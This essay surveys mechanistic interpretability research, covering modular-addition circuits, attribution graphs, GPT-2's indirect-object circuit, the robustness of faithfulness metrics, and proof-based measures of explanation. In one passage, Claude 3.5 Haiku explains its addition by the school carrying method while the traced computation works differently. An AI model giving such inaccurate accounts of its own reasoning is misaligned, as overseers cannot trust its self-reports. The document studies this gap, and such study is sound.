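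Nanda and colleagues checked this account at each stage of the network, much as explanatory faithfulness requires. The weights that turn numbers into activations have sizeable components at only six frequencies, and the later stages use five of these. For 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer, a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency accounts for more than 85 per cent of the unit's variation. The functions cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) account for 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in the signals that should equal them. A weighted sum of five cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the final scores, of which there are more than 1.4 million.

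They also replaced the activations of the 433 units with the formulas, which raised the network's error by only 3 per cent and didn't change its accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the final scores greatly increased the error, while removing everything else reduced it by 70 per cent. This suggests that most of what the account leaves out is noise. It also means that the account describes a slightly better network than the real one, so it can't fully explain the errors that remain.

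### Changing the modulus and the frequency

Like the keypad algebra, the trigonometry shows what the behaviour depends on. Adding 7 moves a point through a whole number of turns, which leaves it where it was. If each step were an eighth of a turn instead of a seventh, the same calculation would add with a modulus of 8 and give 1 for 5 + 4. For 3 + 4 it would produce a tie between 0 and 6, because the right answer would be 7, which the network cannot output.

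A frequency of 1.5 would fail differently, because adding 7 would move a point one and a half turns, to the opposite side of the circle. The network would still get sums below 7 right, but it would give the correct answer to 5 + 4 the lowest possible score, −1. Whole-number frequencies can also fail if the modulus isn't prime. With a modulus of 6 and a frequency of 2, numbers that are three apart land on the same point, so the network would need another frequency to tell them apart.

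These are deductions about an idealised algorithm, but results from trained networks support some of them. Nanda and colleagues obtained broadly consistent results with other prime moduli. They also trained four more networks with modulus 113 from different random starting weights, and each learned a different set of frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. All four did worse than guessing when the researchers removed those frequencies. The trigonometry explains why such different sets of frequencies all work, which a list of the first network's active units could not do.

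There is also some evidence, though it is disputed, that the explanation extends beyond addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts how later researchers treated rotation as one case of a more general operation and applied the same idea to networks that combine permutations, or reorderings of a list. Other researchers have proposed an incompatible account of the permutation networks. Even for modular addition, different training settings can lead to different circuits.

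### Why the middle layer gives the right result

One step of the 2023 account was still only an observation. Nanda and colleagues found the right sines and cosines coming out of the middle layer, but didn't explain how its units produce them when they can only add up weighted inputs and replace negative totals with zero. Later that year, Zhong and colleagues studied related networks and established what the middle layer does by running it on every possible input, the counterpart of the sixteen keypad divisions. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, object that this gives no understanding of how the layer works.

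Yip and colleagues filled the gap for a simpler design with a modulus of 59, in which the attention heads always weight both numbers equally. These networks average the two numbers' positions on the circle to get the point midway between them. In the example with modulus 7, the midpoint of 5 and 4 is at an angle of 231.4 degrees. The sum belongs at twice that angle, 462.9 degrees, which is equivalent to 102.9 degrees. The middle layer therefore has to double the angle.

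It does so with units that each have a preferred direction. A unit is active only if the midpoint lies within 90 degrees of that direction, and when active it pushes the output towards twice its preferred angle. Suppose six units have preferred directions 60 degrees apart, starting from 0. For a midpoint at 231.4 degrees, the units at 180, 240 and 300 degrees are active, with relative strengths of 0.62, 0.99 and 0.37. They push towards 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and the combined push points to about 96 degrees. The right answer, 2, is at 102.9 degrees and its neighbours are more than 50 degrees away, so six units are enough to pick it out.

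With many evenly spread units, symmetry removes the remaining error. For every unit whose preferred direction is a little clockwise of the midpoint, an equally active unit lies the same distance anticlockwise. Their sideways pushes cancel, leaving a push towards exactly double the midpoint's angle. If θ is the midpoint's direction and φ runs over all preferred directions in a full turn, the total is

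∫ max(0, cos(θ − φ)) cos(2φ − wc) dφ = ⅔ cos(2θ − wc)

Since 2θ equals w(a+b), this is the score cos(w(a+b−c)) again, multiplied by two thirds. A real layer has a limited number of units, so it approximates the integral by adding up rectangles, one for each unit. Lange would presumably welcome this explanation, because it traces the doubling to a symmetry in how the units are arranged.

In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, the units' output angles were almost exactly double their preferred angles. The approximation error, measured over all inputs, was 3 to 5 per cent. The researchers also proved an upper limit on the error without running the layer on every input, but it was much looser, at 48 to 70 per cent depending on the frequency. They attribute the difference to what they did not yet understand, including how errors on one part of the circle partly cancel errors on the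 next.

Yip and colleagues also show why matching outputs isn't enough. When two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, so the signal from averaging should be weak. Yet the formula that Nanda's team had found, which doesn't have this weakness, accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in the scores, compared with 86 per cent for the averaging formula. Someone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the network used the 2023 method from Nanda's team. Yip and colleagues found that it does average the positions, but that the same units also carry a smaller signal at twice the main frequency, which supports the right answer just where the averaging signal fades.

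The account fits some networks better than others. Of 151 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and training examples, 100 had units whose input and output frequencies matched throughout. In those 100, the approximation error was below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the frequencies tested. The account also covers only the averaging design, so it doesn't show how the middle layer of the original network works. For two-layer networks, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) addresses the separate question of why training produces such frequencies from random starting weights.

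### Tracing a language model's steps

Modular addition has a known mathematical structure that researchers can look for. Most of what a language model does has no such known structure, and many of the model's units respond to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the steps in the computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

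The researchers studied the model through a partial stand-in, which replaces the units between the attention stages with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the active features raise or lower one another's activity and the score of the output. They then removed the minor parts and grouped similar features by hand.

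One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to raise the score of "Austin". The researchers tested this on the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, while suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give something other than a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

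The California result meets Steiner's requirement fairly well. The researchers named the property that the answer depends on, changed it and got the answer their account predicted. A memorised link directly from Dallas to Austin would not have led to Sacramento. However, the graph shows that the model also has such a link, so the two-step account is true but incomplete.

Addition gives a sharper example of explanatory faithfulness. For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found one path in the model that estimates the total as roughly 92 and another that computes the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That method also gives 95, so it is behaviourally faithful for this sum, but its steps differ from those the researchers found.

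The path for the last digit relies on something like a memorised table of one-digit sums. This part of the account resembles a brute-force proof because each entry stands alone, but the model uses the entries widely. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model has to add the volume number to a year ending in 9 to get the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model gave 1998. The same account therefore covers two tasks that look unrelated, the kind of breadth Kitcher valued.

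### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is based on their own judgement, and they chose their published examples from the successes. They say that even in these examples they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe several reasons for the failures. The graphs take as given where the model's attention heads attend, which is sometimes what needs explaining. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that it attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model chooses B because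 B is marked as correct, but not how it identified 1945 as the right year.

Other gaps arise because the stand-in doesn't reproduce the model's activations exactly, so the researchers add correction terms that nobody can interpret. In one test, the model refused a request for password-stealing software written in scrambled spelling. The researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from, because almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was correction terms. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, so they can miss cases where a model gives an answer because something suppressed the alternative.

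The correction terms expose a weakness in the definition of explanatory faithfulness. They make the stand-in's activations equal to the model's on the prompt under study, so comparing values there would give a perfect score even if the two reached those values in different ways. Ameisen and colleagues apply a stricter test by checking whether changing an activation has the same effects in both. One layer later the effects are fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grow from layer to layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say elsewhere that an explanation should match a network's causal structure at every stage, and the graphs meet this stronger requirement only in part.

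### Networks built to be easier to explain

Researchers can avoid a stand-in by training a network whose own parts are easier to follow. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They forced most of the weights in small language models to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. They then removed everything a model didn't need for a given task. One task was to close a quoted string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit they found, one signal shows that a quotation mark is present and another shows whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the place where the closing mark belongs.

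This account is short, and the network itself performs the steps it describes. But sparser weights made the models less capable. Larger models eased this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they had only preliminary results on using the method to explain ordinary models.

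## The case that circuit tests confirm where a behaviour is computed, not why

The accounts of modular addition and the toy network describe what the parts hold as well as which parts matter. A circuit can pass the standard tests without anyone knowing what its parts hold. With everything else removed, the toy network's circuit for the first output still gives the right answer on all 4,096 pairs, so its behavioural faithfulness is perfect. But an experimenter who found the circuit by ablation may not know what the difference unit computes. They have learned that a smaller network also gives the larger number, and can still ask why it does.

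Sceptics argue that much circuit research doesn't explain why the parts it identifies produce a behaviour. Ablation and patching show only that the behaviour depends on those parts, and a circuit that reproduces the outputs only restates the behaviour in fewer parts. One heavily studied circuit is a good test of this argument because the researchers who found it also proposed a role for each part.

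### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers filled 15 templates with random names, places and items, then subtracted the model's score for the wrong name from its score for the right one. Across 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3 per cent of the time.

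A model can get the right answer by finding all the names, discarding the one that appears twice and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads carry out these steps. They found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, which copies a head's value from another run but only along chosen connections. The other run used the same sentence with three unrelated names.

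Three late heads, the "name movers", raise the score of "Mary" directly. On average they give 59 per cent of their attention to that name, so most of what they copy comes from its position. To check whether the heads copy names in general, the researchers multiplied the model's early internal values for various names by each head's weights. For all three heads, the original name was among the top five results more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

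The name movers favour "Mary" because of four earlier heads, called S-inhibition heads (S for subject). When the researchers patched these, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads depend on heads that detect the repetition, some of which attend from the second "John" to the first. These detecting heads could be passing on either the repeated name or its position. Patching in their values from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8 per cent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the position information had at least 88 per cent.

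These findings give reasons, because the copying test shows what the name movers do with whatever they attend to, and the position test identifies the property the later heads rely on. For other parts of the model, Wang and colleagues knew only the location. Two heads lower the score of the right name, and the researchers could only speculate that this limits the penalty for confident mistakes. They didn't know what makes the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". They also left the layers of units between the attention stages largely unexamined, although the model can't do the task when all of these layers except the first are knocked out.

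Wang and colleagues then scored the circuit in three ways:

- **Faithfulness.** With every head outside the circuit overwritten by its average value, the gap between the names was 87 per cent of the full model's.
- **Completeness.** The circuit and the full model should remain alike when both lose the same heads. They did for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but a targeted search found sets for which the two gaps differed by as much as 3.09, almost the size of the original gap.
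- **Minimality.** Every head in the circuit made a difference of at least 1 per cent of the original gap, in some cases only after the removal of other heads.

All three scores are confirmations, because they would be the same if someone deleted every description of a head's role and kept only the list of 26 heads. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right name's score, came closer to the full model's gap (within 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit), although it was easier to show that it was incomplete.

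The proposed roles did lead to a prediction that the list alone would not suggest. If the model tells the names apart by detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. The researchers tested this with passages such as "John and Mary went to the store. Mary had a good day ...". The model rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, it did so 0.4 per cent of the time.

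Wang and colleagues concede that people could have found these examples without the circuit. The rule also doesn't explain why the model still preferred "Mary" in the other 77 per cent of cases, since it would discard both names. The account may not apply to larger models either. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, some of the heads that directly affected the output didn't attend to either name.

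### Whether dependence is already explanation

Defenders of circuits can reply that, on James Woodward's account, explaining an outcome means showing how it would have been different if something else had been different. An ablation does this. For example, zeroing the toy network's difference unit changes the output for 7, 3. On this view, knowing which parts an output depends on means knowing something about why it occurs.

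When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers in GPT-2 small, the gap between the names fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. The model would still have answered "Mary" without the heads that normally supply that answer. Philosophers face the same problem with any cause that has a backup, and a common solution is to hold the backup in its actual state while changing the cause. Path patching does this by changing what the name movers send to the output while keeping the other heads at their original values, and the gap then falls sharply.

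The reply refutes the claim that ablation explains nothing. But Woodward also holds that an account explains more if it answers more questions about what would have happened, and ablation answers few. Zeroing the difference unit shows only what would happen at zero, but someone who knows what the unit holds can predict what would happen at any value. The sceptic can therefore still make the weaker objection that the standard tests support only shallow explanations.

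### Scores that change with the method

Woodward's account also requires a definite answer to what would happen if a part were switched off, but for circuits the answer can depend on how the experimenter switches it off. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. It then retested the indirect-object circuit in several ways.

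Their score is the percentage of the full model's gap that the circuit recovers. A score above 100 per cent means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model does, and a score below zero means it favours the wrong one. The original 87 per cent came from overwriting whole heads with average values. When Miller and colleagues overwrote connections between heads instead, the typical score was well above 100 per cent, even though this method best matches the circuit that Wang's team described. Using values from one other sentence instead of an average tended to lower the score, as did overwriting the heads at every position in the sentence. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero.

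Even the order of the arithmetic affects a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's gaps on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging the gaps first gives 2 out of 2.5, or 80 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 50 and 200 per cent, which average 125 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the other order.

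The scores also varied widely between sentences, with a few outliers reaching tens of thousands of per cent. A good average can therefore hide sentences on which the circuit does much better or much worse than the model. The model's failures need explaining too. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small was 79.7 per cent accurate in the paper's own run of the task.

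This variation arises partly because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny hand-built network that tracks the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero destroys the information, while copying in its value from another input leaves it intact. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether tracking position counts as part of the task.

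Similarly, zeroing heads in GPT-2 small can show what makes the model output a name at all, while replacing their outputs with average values preserves that and isolates the choice between "Mary" and "John". Two scores that differ for this reason can both be right. This defence doesn't cover the order of the arithmetic or the number of sentences used to compute the averages, because these also affected the score but don't change what needs explaining.

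### Statistical tests of circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applies three strict tests to six published circuits. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model each outperform the other on 40 to 60% of inputs. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the performance of what remains is still statistically related to the full model's. The minimality test adds random connections to the circuit and checks whether any of the original connections matter no more than these.

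| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence (hand-built) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Proportion of x's (hand-built) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Next variable name in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

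The last two circuits come from GPT-2 small, and the others from much smaller networks. A circuit can fail a strict test without being arbitrary. The indirect-object circuit matched the model significantly better than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. But the researchers could remove about 20 per cent of its connections, and about half of those in the circuit that chooses a later year, without making either circuit less faithful.

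Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data showed no clear departure from the ideal, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss one. Even passing every test would explain little about why a network works. People know why the hand-built networks work because someone wrote a program and translated it into weights, but a list of the same connections would pass all three tests without describing that program.

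### Testing the reason as well as the parts

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis about what information the parts of a circuit carry. The experimenter replaces a part's value with its value from another input that is equivalent under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the behaviour should persist.

One hypothesis is that the toy network's difference unit holds the excess of x over y. If so, copying the unit's value from a run on 9, 5 into a run on 7, 3 should not change the output, because both pairs have the same excess. The value is 4 in both runs, and the output stays at 7. A second hypothesis is that the unit holds the larger number. If so, copying its value from a run on 7, 1 into the run on 7, 3 should not change the output either. The copied value is 6, however, and the output becomes 9, which refutes the second hypothesis.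 Both hypotheses are about the same unit, so a test of only which parts are involved could not have distinguished them.

Wang's position test works in a similar way. If the detecting heads pass on the position of the first "John", their values from a sentence with another repeated name in that position should work almost as well as the original values, and they did.

This is a better reply to the sceptic than Woodward's, because the test can refute a proposed reason even when the list of parts is correct. But passing it doesn't guarantee a good reason. The hypothesis that the difference unit holds "everything about x and y" can't fail, because it allows swaps only between identical inputs. A full record of the arithmetic would also pass. The test also can't distinguish "the excess" from "ten times the excess", since both treat the same pairs as equivalent. A pass is therefore the strongest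 evidence when the hypothesis permits many swaps that would do damage if it were false.

A rigorous circuit test can also require too much computation to run. It treats every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues say such tests are often intractable and left them out of their study.

### Finding a fact and changing it

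Researchers often check that they have found the right place in a network by changing the behaviour there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this check works for facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They located the facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For example, given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original values a few layers at a time to see where the probability recovers.

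Hase and colleagues compared the tracing results for 652 facts with the success of ROME, a method that edits the weights of a single layer to make the model give a chosen false answer. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best where the tracing effect is strongest. But the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual target in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

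These percentages need careful reading because ROME succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation on average, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the share explained.

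The toy network shows that the correct location of a computation can still be a poor guide to editing. On the input 7, 3, the first output depends on the difference unit, but an editor could change that output from 7 to 9 by adding 2 at the last step, without touching the unit. Hase and colleagues suggest that edits to GPT-J may similarly override information stored in other layers. They conclude that tracing and editing address different questions, and that their results don't make the tracing wrong. The results do undermine the common practice of treating a successful edit as evidence that the behaviour originates where the edit was made.

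### How far the claims outrun the evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about networks by the evidence they need, using three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its example is a model that refuses harmful requests. At the lowest level, the claim is that some activations predict refusal. At the next, the claim is that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. At the highest, the claim is about what change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it answered.

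Ablation and patching belong to the middle level. They support the claim that changing a circuit alters the behaviour on the tested prompts, but not the claim that it is "the" circuit, because other circuits might produce the same outputs. Joshi and colleagues also place at the highest level any claim that a part was necessary for a particular output. This seems too strict for a network, because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with the part overwritten. But they are right that the experimenter must specify what stays fixed, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small show.

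In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5 per cent of 185 claims could be read as stronger than the method supported. The average rate was highest, at 64 per cent, in papers on finding circuits. Typically, a paper reported a patching result but wrote that part of the model "encodes" or "performs" something. The scheme counted such verbs as strong claims even when the paper hedged them. Language models did most of the labelling, with only moderate agreement. Excluding cases that rested only on conventional wording lowered the figure to 47 per cent. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how readers could interpret the wording, not whether the findings were reliable.

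In their survey, Barez and colleagues state that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour, but cite no source for this range. They also warn that even a correctly identified mechanism may not give reliable control over the behaviour, partly because other components can compensate for a change.

Barez and colleagues propose judging mechanistic accounts on five dimensions. Four concern whether the account identifies the right parts, covers the whole behaviour, stays stable when incidental choices change, and picks out parts that are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour. The other is whether the account helps people, for example by letting them predict the model's outputs on new inputs better than people who haven't seen the account. A list of heads with no stated roles could do well on the first four of these but would give people little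 help.

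## The case that explaining is a matter of degree

Some researchers treat explaining as a matter of degree, whereas defenders and critics of circuits mostly treat it as something that an account either does or fails to do. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, count even a brute-force proof as an explanation, though a very bad one. Suppose a circuit of logic gates has n inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, and someone checks all 2ⁿ combinations to prove that it always outputs TRUE. We are then left wondering why all 2ⁿ checks came out the same way, which is no less mysterious than why the circuit never outputs FALSE.

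The keypad divisions have the same defect. A random whole number has a 1 in 37 chance of being divisible by 37, so sixteen exact divisions look like sixteen coincidences. In the algebra, all sixteen follow from one fact about the spacing of the digits. On a scale of this kind, the algebra explains more than the divisions do because it leaves less to chance, and nobody has to decide where confirming stops and explaining starts.

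Faithfulness can't measure how much an account explains, since even "I ran the model" is completely faithful, as Jason Gross notes in the slides for a talk, *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability*. He and others have instead tried measuring explanations by the length of the proofs they make possible. A compact proof about a network is much shorter than checking every input because it uses knowledge of the network's structure.

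### How the networks find the largest number

Gross and colleagues built the first prototype with 151 one-layer networks that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has a single attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and raises each number's output score in proportion to the attention that number gets. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it.

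For the list 12, 40, 58, 57, these average figures give 58 about 77 per cent of the attention and 57 nearly all the rest. Full attention to a number would put its score about 22 points above the others, so 58 ends up about 12 points ahead of 57. The hardest lists are those like 57, 57, 58, 57, where the attention to all three copies of the runner-up counts towards its score. Here 58 gets 53 per cent of the attention and leads by only about 1.5 points.

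This account supports a prediction of the sort Steiner wanted. If a list of five numbers contained four 57s and one 58, the 57s would together get more attention than the 58, so a network that handled such lists would need a steeper preference for large numbers. The account also has a known gap. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only in the roughly 0.01 per cent of lists where all four numbers are that small.

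### Proving how often they are right

Each proof about these networks consists of a procedure that computes a number from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights. The argument is short compared with the procedure's calculation, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the arithmetic the procedure requires.

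It takes no work to prove that a network is at least 0 per cent accurate. Running the network on half of all input lists can prove an accuracy of up to 50 per cent, and running it on every list gives the exact figure. Filan (2025) discusses with Gross how the provable accuracy rises steadily with work in *40*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Gross treats this relationship as the baseline for someone with no understanding of the network. Someone who does understand it should be able to prove more with the same work.

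To handle the parts of the network they don't understand, the prover uses what Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. The prover assumes that every unexplained part takes whatever values would most hurt the network's performance, rather than replacing those values with zero or an average.

For example, the networks have a direct connection from the last number in the list to the output, which bypasses the attention head. It typically changes the scores by about 2.5 points. Suppose a prover knows only that this connection might cut the right answer's lead by 2.5 points. The prover can count the list 12, 40, 58, 57 as correct, since 58 leads by 12 points. But in 57, 57, 58, 57, the lead is too small to rule out a mistake, so the prover has to count the list as wrong even if the network gets it right. The proven accuracy is the share of lists that the prover can count as correct.

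Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies. One is brute force, and another, the cubic proof, considers only simplified lists made up of the largest number, the last number and copies of at most one other. For the list 12, 40, 58, 57, these include 12, 12, 58, 57 and 40, 40, 58, 57. The researchers proved that if a network of this design is right on all the simplified versions of a list, it is right on the list itself. They also assumed the worst about the order of the numbers. That leaves at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations of three numbers to consider, hence the name "cubic".

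According to Gross, this step needs only the insight that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number. The prover treats everything else as error. Yet the proof takes far less computation than checking every possible list, and the difference grows with the length of the list. Going from four numbers to twenty multiplies the number of possible lists by about 10²⁹, but the work in the cubic proof by only about 25.

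The other 100 strategies are sub-cubic, which means the prover can't check every combination of three numbers and has to use more of the account. Attention falls off so steeply that numbers well below the largest hardly matter, so the prover can treat them as a group and assume the worst about its members. Some strategies also replace the table of attention scores with a simple pattern in which a number's score depends only on its size.

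| Proof | What the prover uses | Proven accuracy | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the network's insides | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the network, and the unimportance of order | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic (best bound) | Also how attention and copying vary with the size of the numbers | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

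The last column gives the number of quantities that a prover would still have to look up if the assumed structure were exactly right. For brute force, this is a score for each of 64 possible answers on each of 2²⁴ lists, or 2³⁰ in all. Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive, but it has exceptions. One strategy that used the simple attention pattern left half as many dimensions unexplained as the best sub-cubic proof, but took about twice as much arithmetic and proved an accuracy of only 67.5 per cent.

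The quality of the account also mattered when the length of the proof stayed the same. Proofs that relied on the simple attention pattern gave tighter guarantees for those of the 151 networks that the pattern fitted better. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the fit accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the guarantee.

### Why the guarantees weaken

The networks' true accuracy is the same whichever proof is used. The drop in proven accuracy to 95.3 and then to 70.2 per cent reflects what the prover doesn't know or lacks the compute to calculate.

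Some of the loss comes from considering parts separately when they work together. Suppose one part of a network adds 10 points to the right answer's lead if the largest number is even and nothing if it is odd, while another part does the reverse. The lead is always 10. But a prover who takes the worst case for each part gets a lead of 0, which is impossible because the largest number would have to be both odd and even. Someone who knows how the second part varies can add its typical contribution to the first part before looking for the worst case, and recover the 10 points. Gross and colleagues used a correction of this kind. Without it, the best sub-cubic guarantee falls from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent.

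The rest of the loss is harder to recover because it comes from what looks like noise. The sum of 100 errors, each randomly +1 or −1, is typically about 10 in size, but the prover has to allow for 100. If the next layer adds 100 such sums, also with random signs, the typical error is about 100 and the worst case is 10,000. The gap between the typical error and the worst case the prover must allow for therefore grows with every layer.

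This happened even in networks with one layer. The table of attention scores is the product of four smaller tables, and the simple pattern fits that product very well. But when Gross and colleagues simplified the four tables separately to avoid multiplying them out, the worst-case errors compounded until the guarantee was useless. They suspect that often no short description exists of why such errors cancel in practice. If so, a guarantee can be poor even when no one has missed a mechanism, because the remaining parts may not have one.

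Gross and colleagues also concede that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights, though they learned some details, for example that the direct connection's effect hardly depends on the last number. But they understood how the networks worked before they wrote the proofs, so the experiment is better evidence that understanding shortens proofs than that short proofs bring understanding.

### Later proofs and larger networks

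The study of modular addition provides some evidence for the second claim. Yip and colleagues set out to bound the middle layer's error with work proportional to its number of weights. This ruled out brute force and led them to their explanation in terms of rectangles under a curve. In later work on networks that perform group operations, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee with a proof of the same length.

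In all these studies, people wrote the proofs by hand for one kind of network and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof from a crosscoder, which represents the activations at many layers with a single set of features. If each feature passed through the network without affecting the others, a prover could follow the features one at a time instead of running every input. This would save a lot of work, because there are usually far fewer features than inputs.

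Features affect one another because a unit that replaces negative values with zero responds to the features' total, so the proof includes an error term for these interactions. For the small story-writing model in the main experiments, the guarantee was informative within a single layer but not for the whole model. The researchers didn't expect better from features alone, and they treat the error as a measure of how much a list of features leaves unexplained.

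They also trained new crosscoders with a penalty on interactions. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at each unit supplied about 30 per cent of the total size of the features' contributions there. The penalty raised this to 60 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy. In one test on the middle layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit preserved 63 per cent of what a penalised crosscoder's full reconstruction achieved, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary one. However, this makes the stand-in easier to analyse, which doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the network's own steps.

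Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, check that closeness with a different kind of guarantee, a calculated limit on how far a stand-in's values can depart from the language model's when synonyms replace words in a sentence. For GPT-2, the limits were loose, especially in later layers. Retraining one stand-in to improve the guarantee tightened its limit by about 90 per cent, but only two or three of its 20 most active features were certain to stay in the top 20 when words were swapped. Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21 per cent of the smallest rewordings. The method works one layer at a time and doesn't yet scale to a whole model.

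Gross has suggested training networks further to suppress the noise that does nothing, so that provers no longer have to bound it. That wouldn't help with noise from parts of the network that are useful for other tasks. He told Filan he had found no fundamental obstacle to larger proofs. But researchers at the Alignment Research Center, which funded the original experiment, think guarantees for large networks are unworkable because a proof has to rule out every harmful interaction, including those nobody has reason to expect.

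### Explaining without proving

The centre's alternative is a heuristic explanation, a best estimate deduced from known structure, assuming there is no other structure until someone points it out. For the 100 random errors, the estimate would be a typical total of about 10, instead of allowing for a total of 100.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this reasoning with twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were unrelated, both would hold for about one x in (ln N)². There would then be about N/(ln N)² pairs below N, which grows without limit as N does.

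A heuristic explanation is always open to revision when someone notices a connection it left out. For example, a first estimate of how many pairs of primes differ by 2 might treat x and x + 2 as independent. But a prime above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is odd too and more likely to be prime than a random number. This and similar corrections raise the estimate by about 30 per cent. Assuming independence would also wrongly predict infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, until someone noticed that one number in each pair is even.

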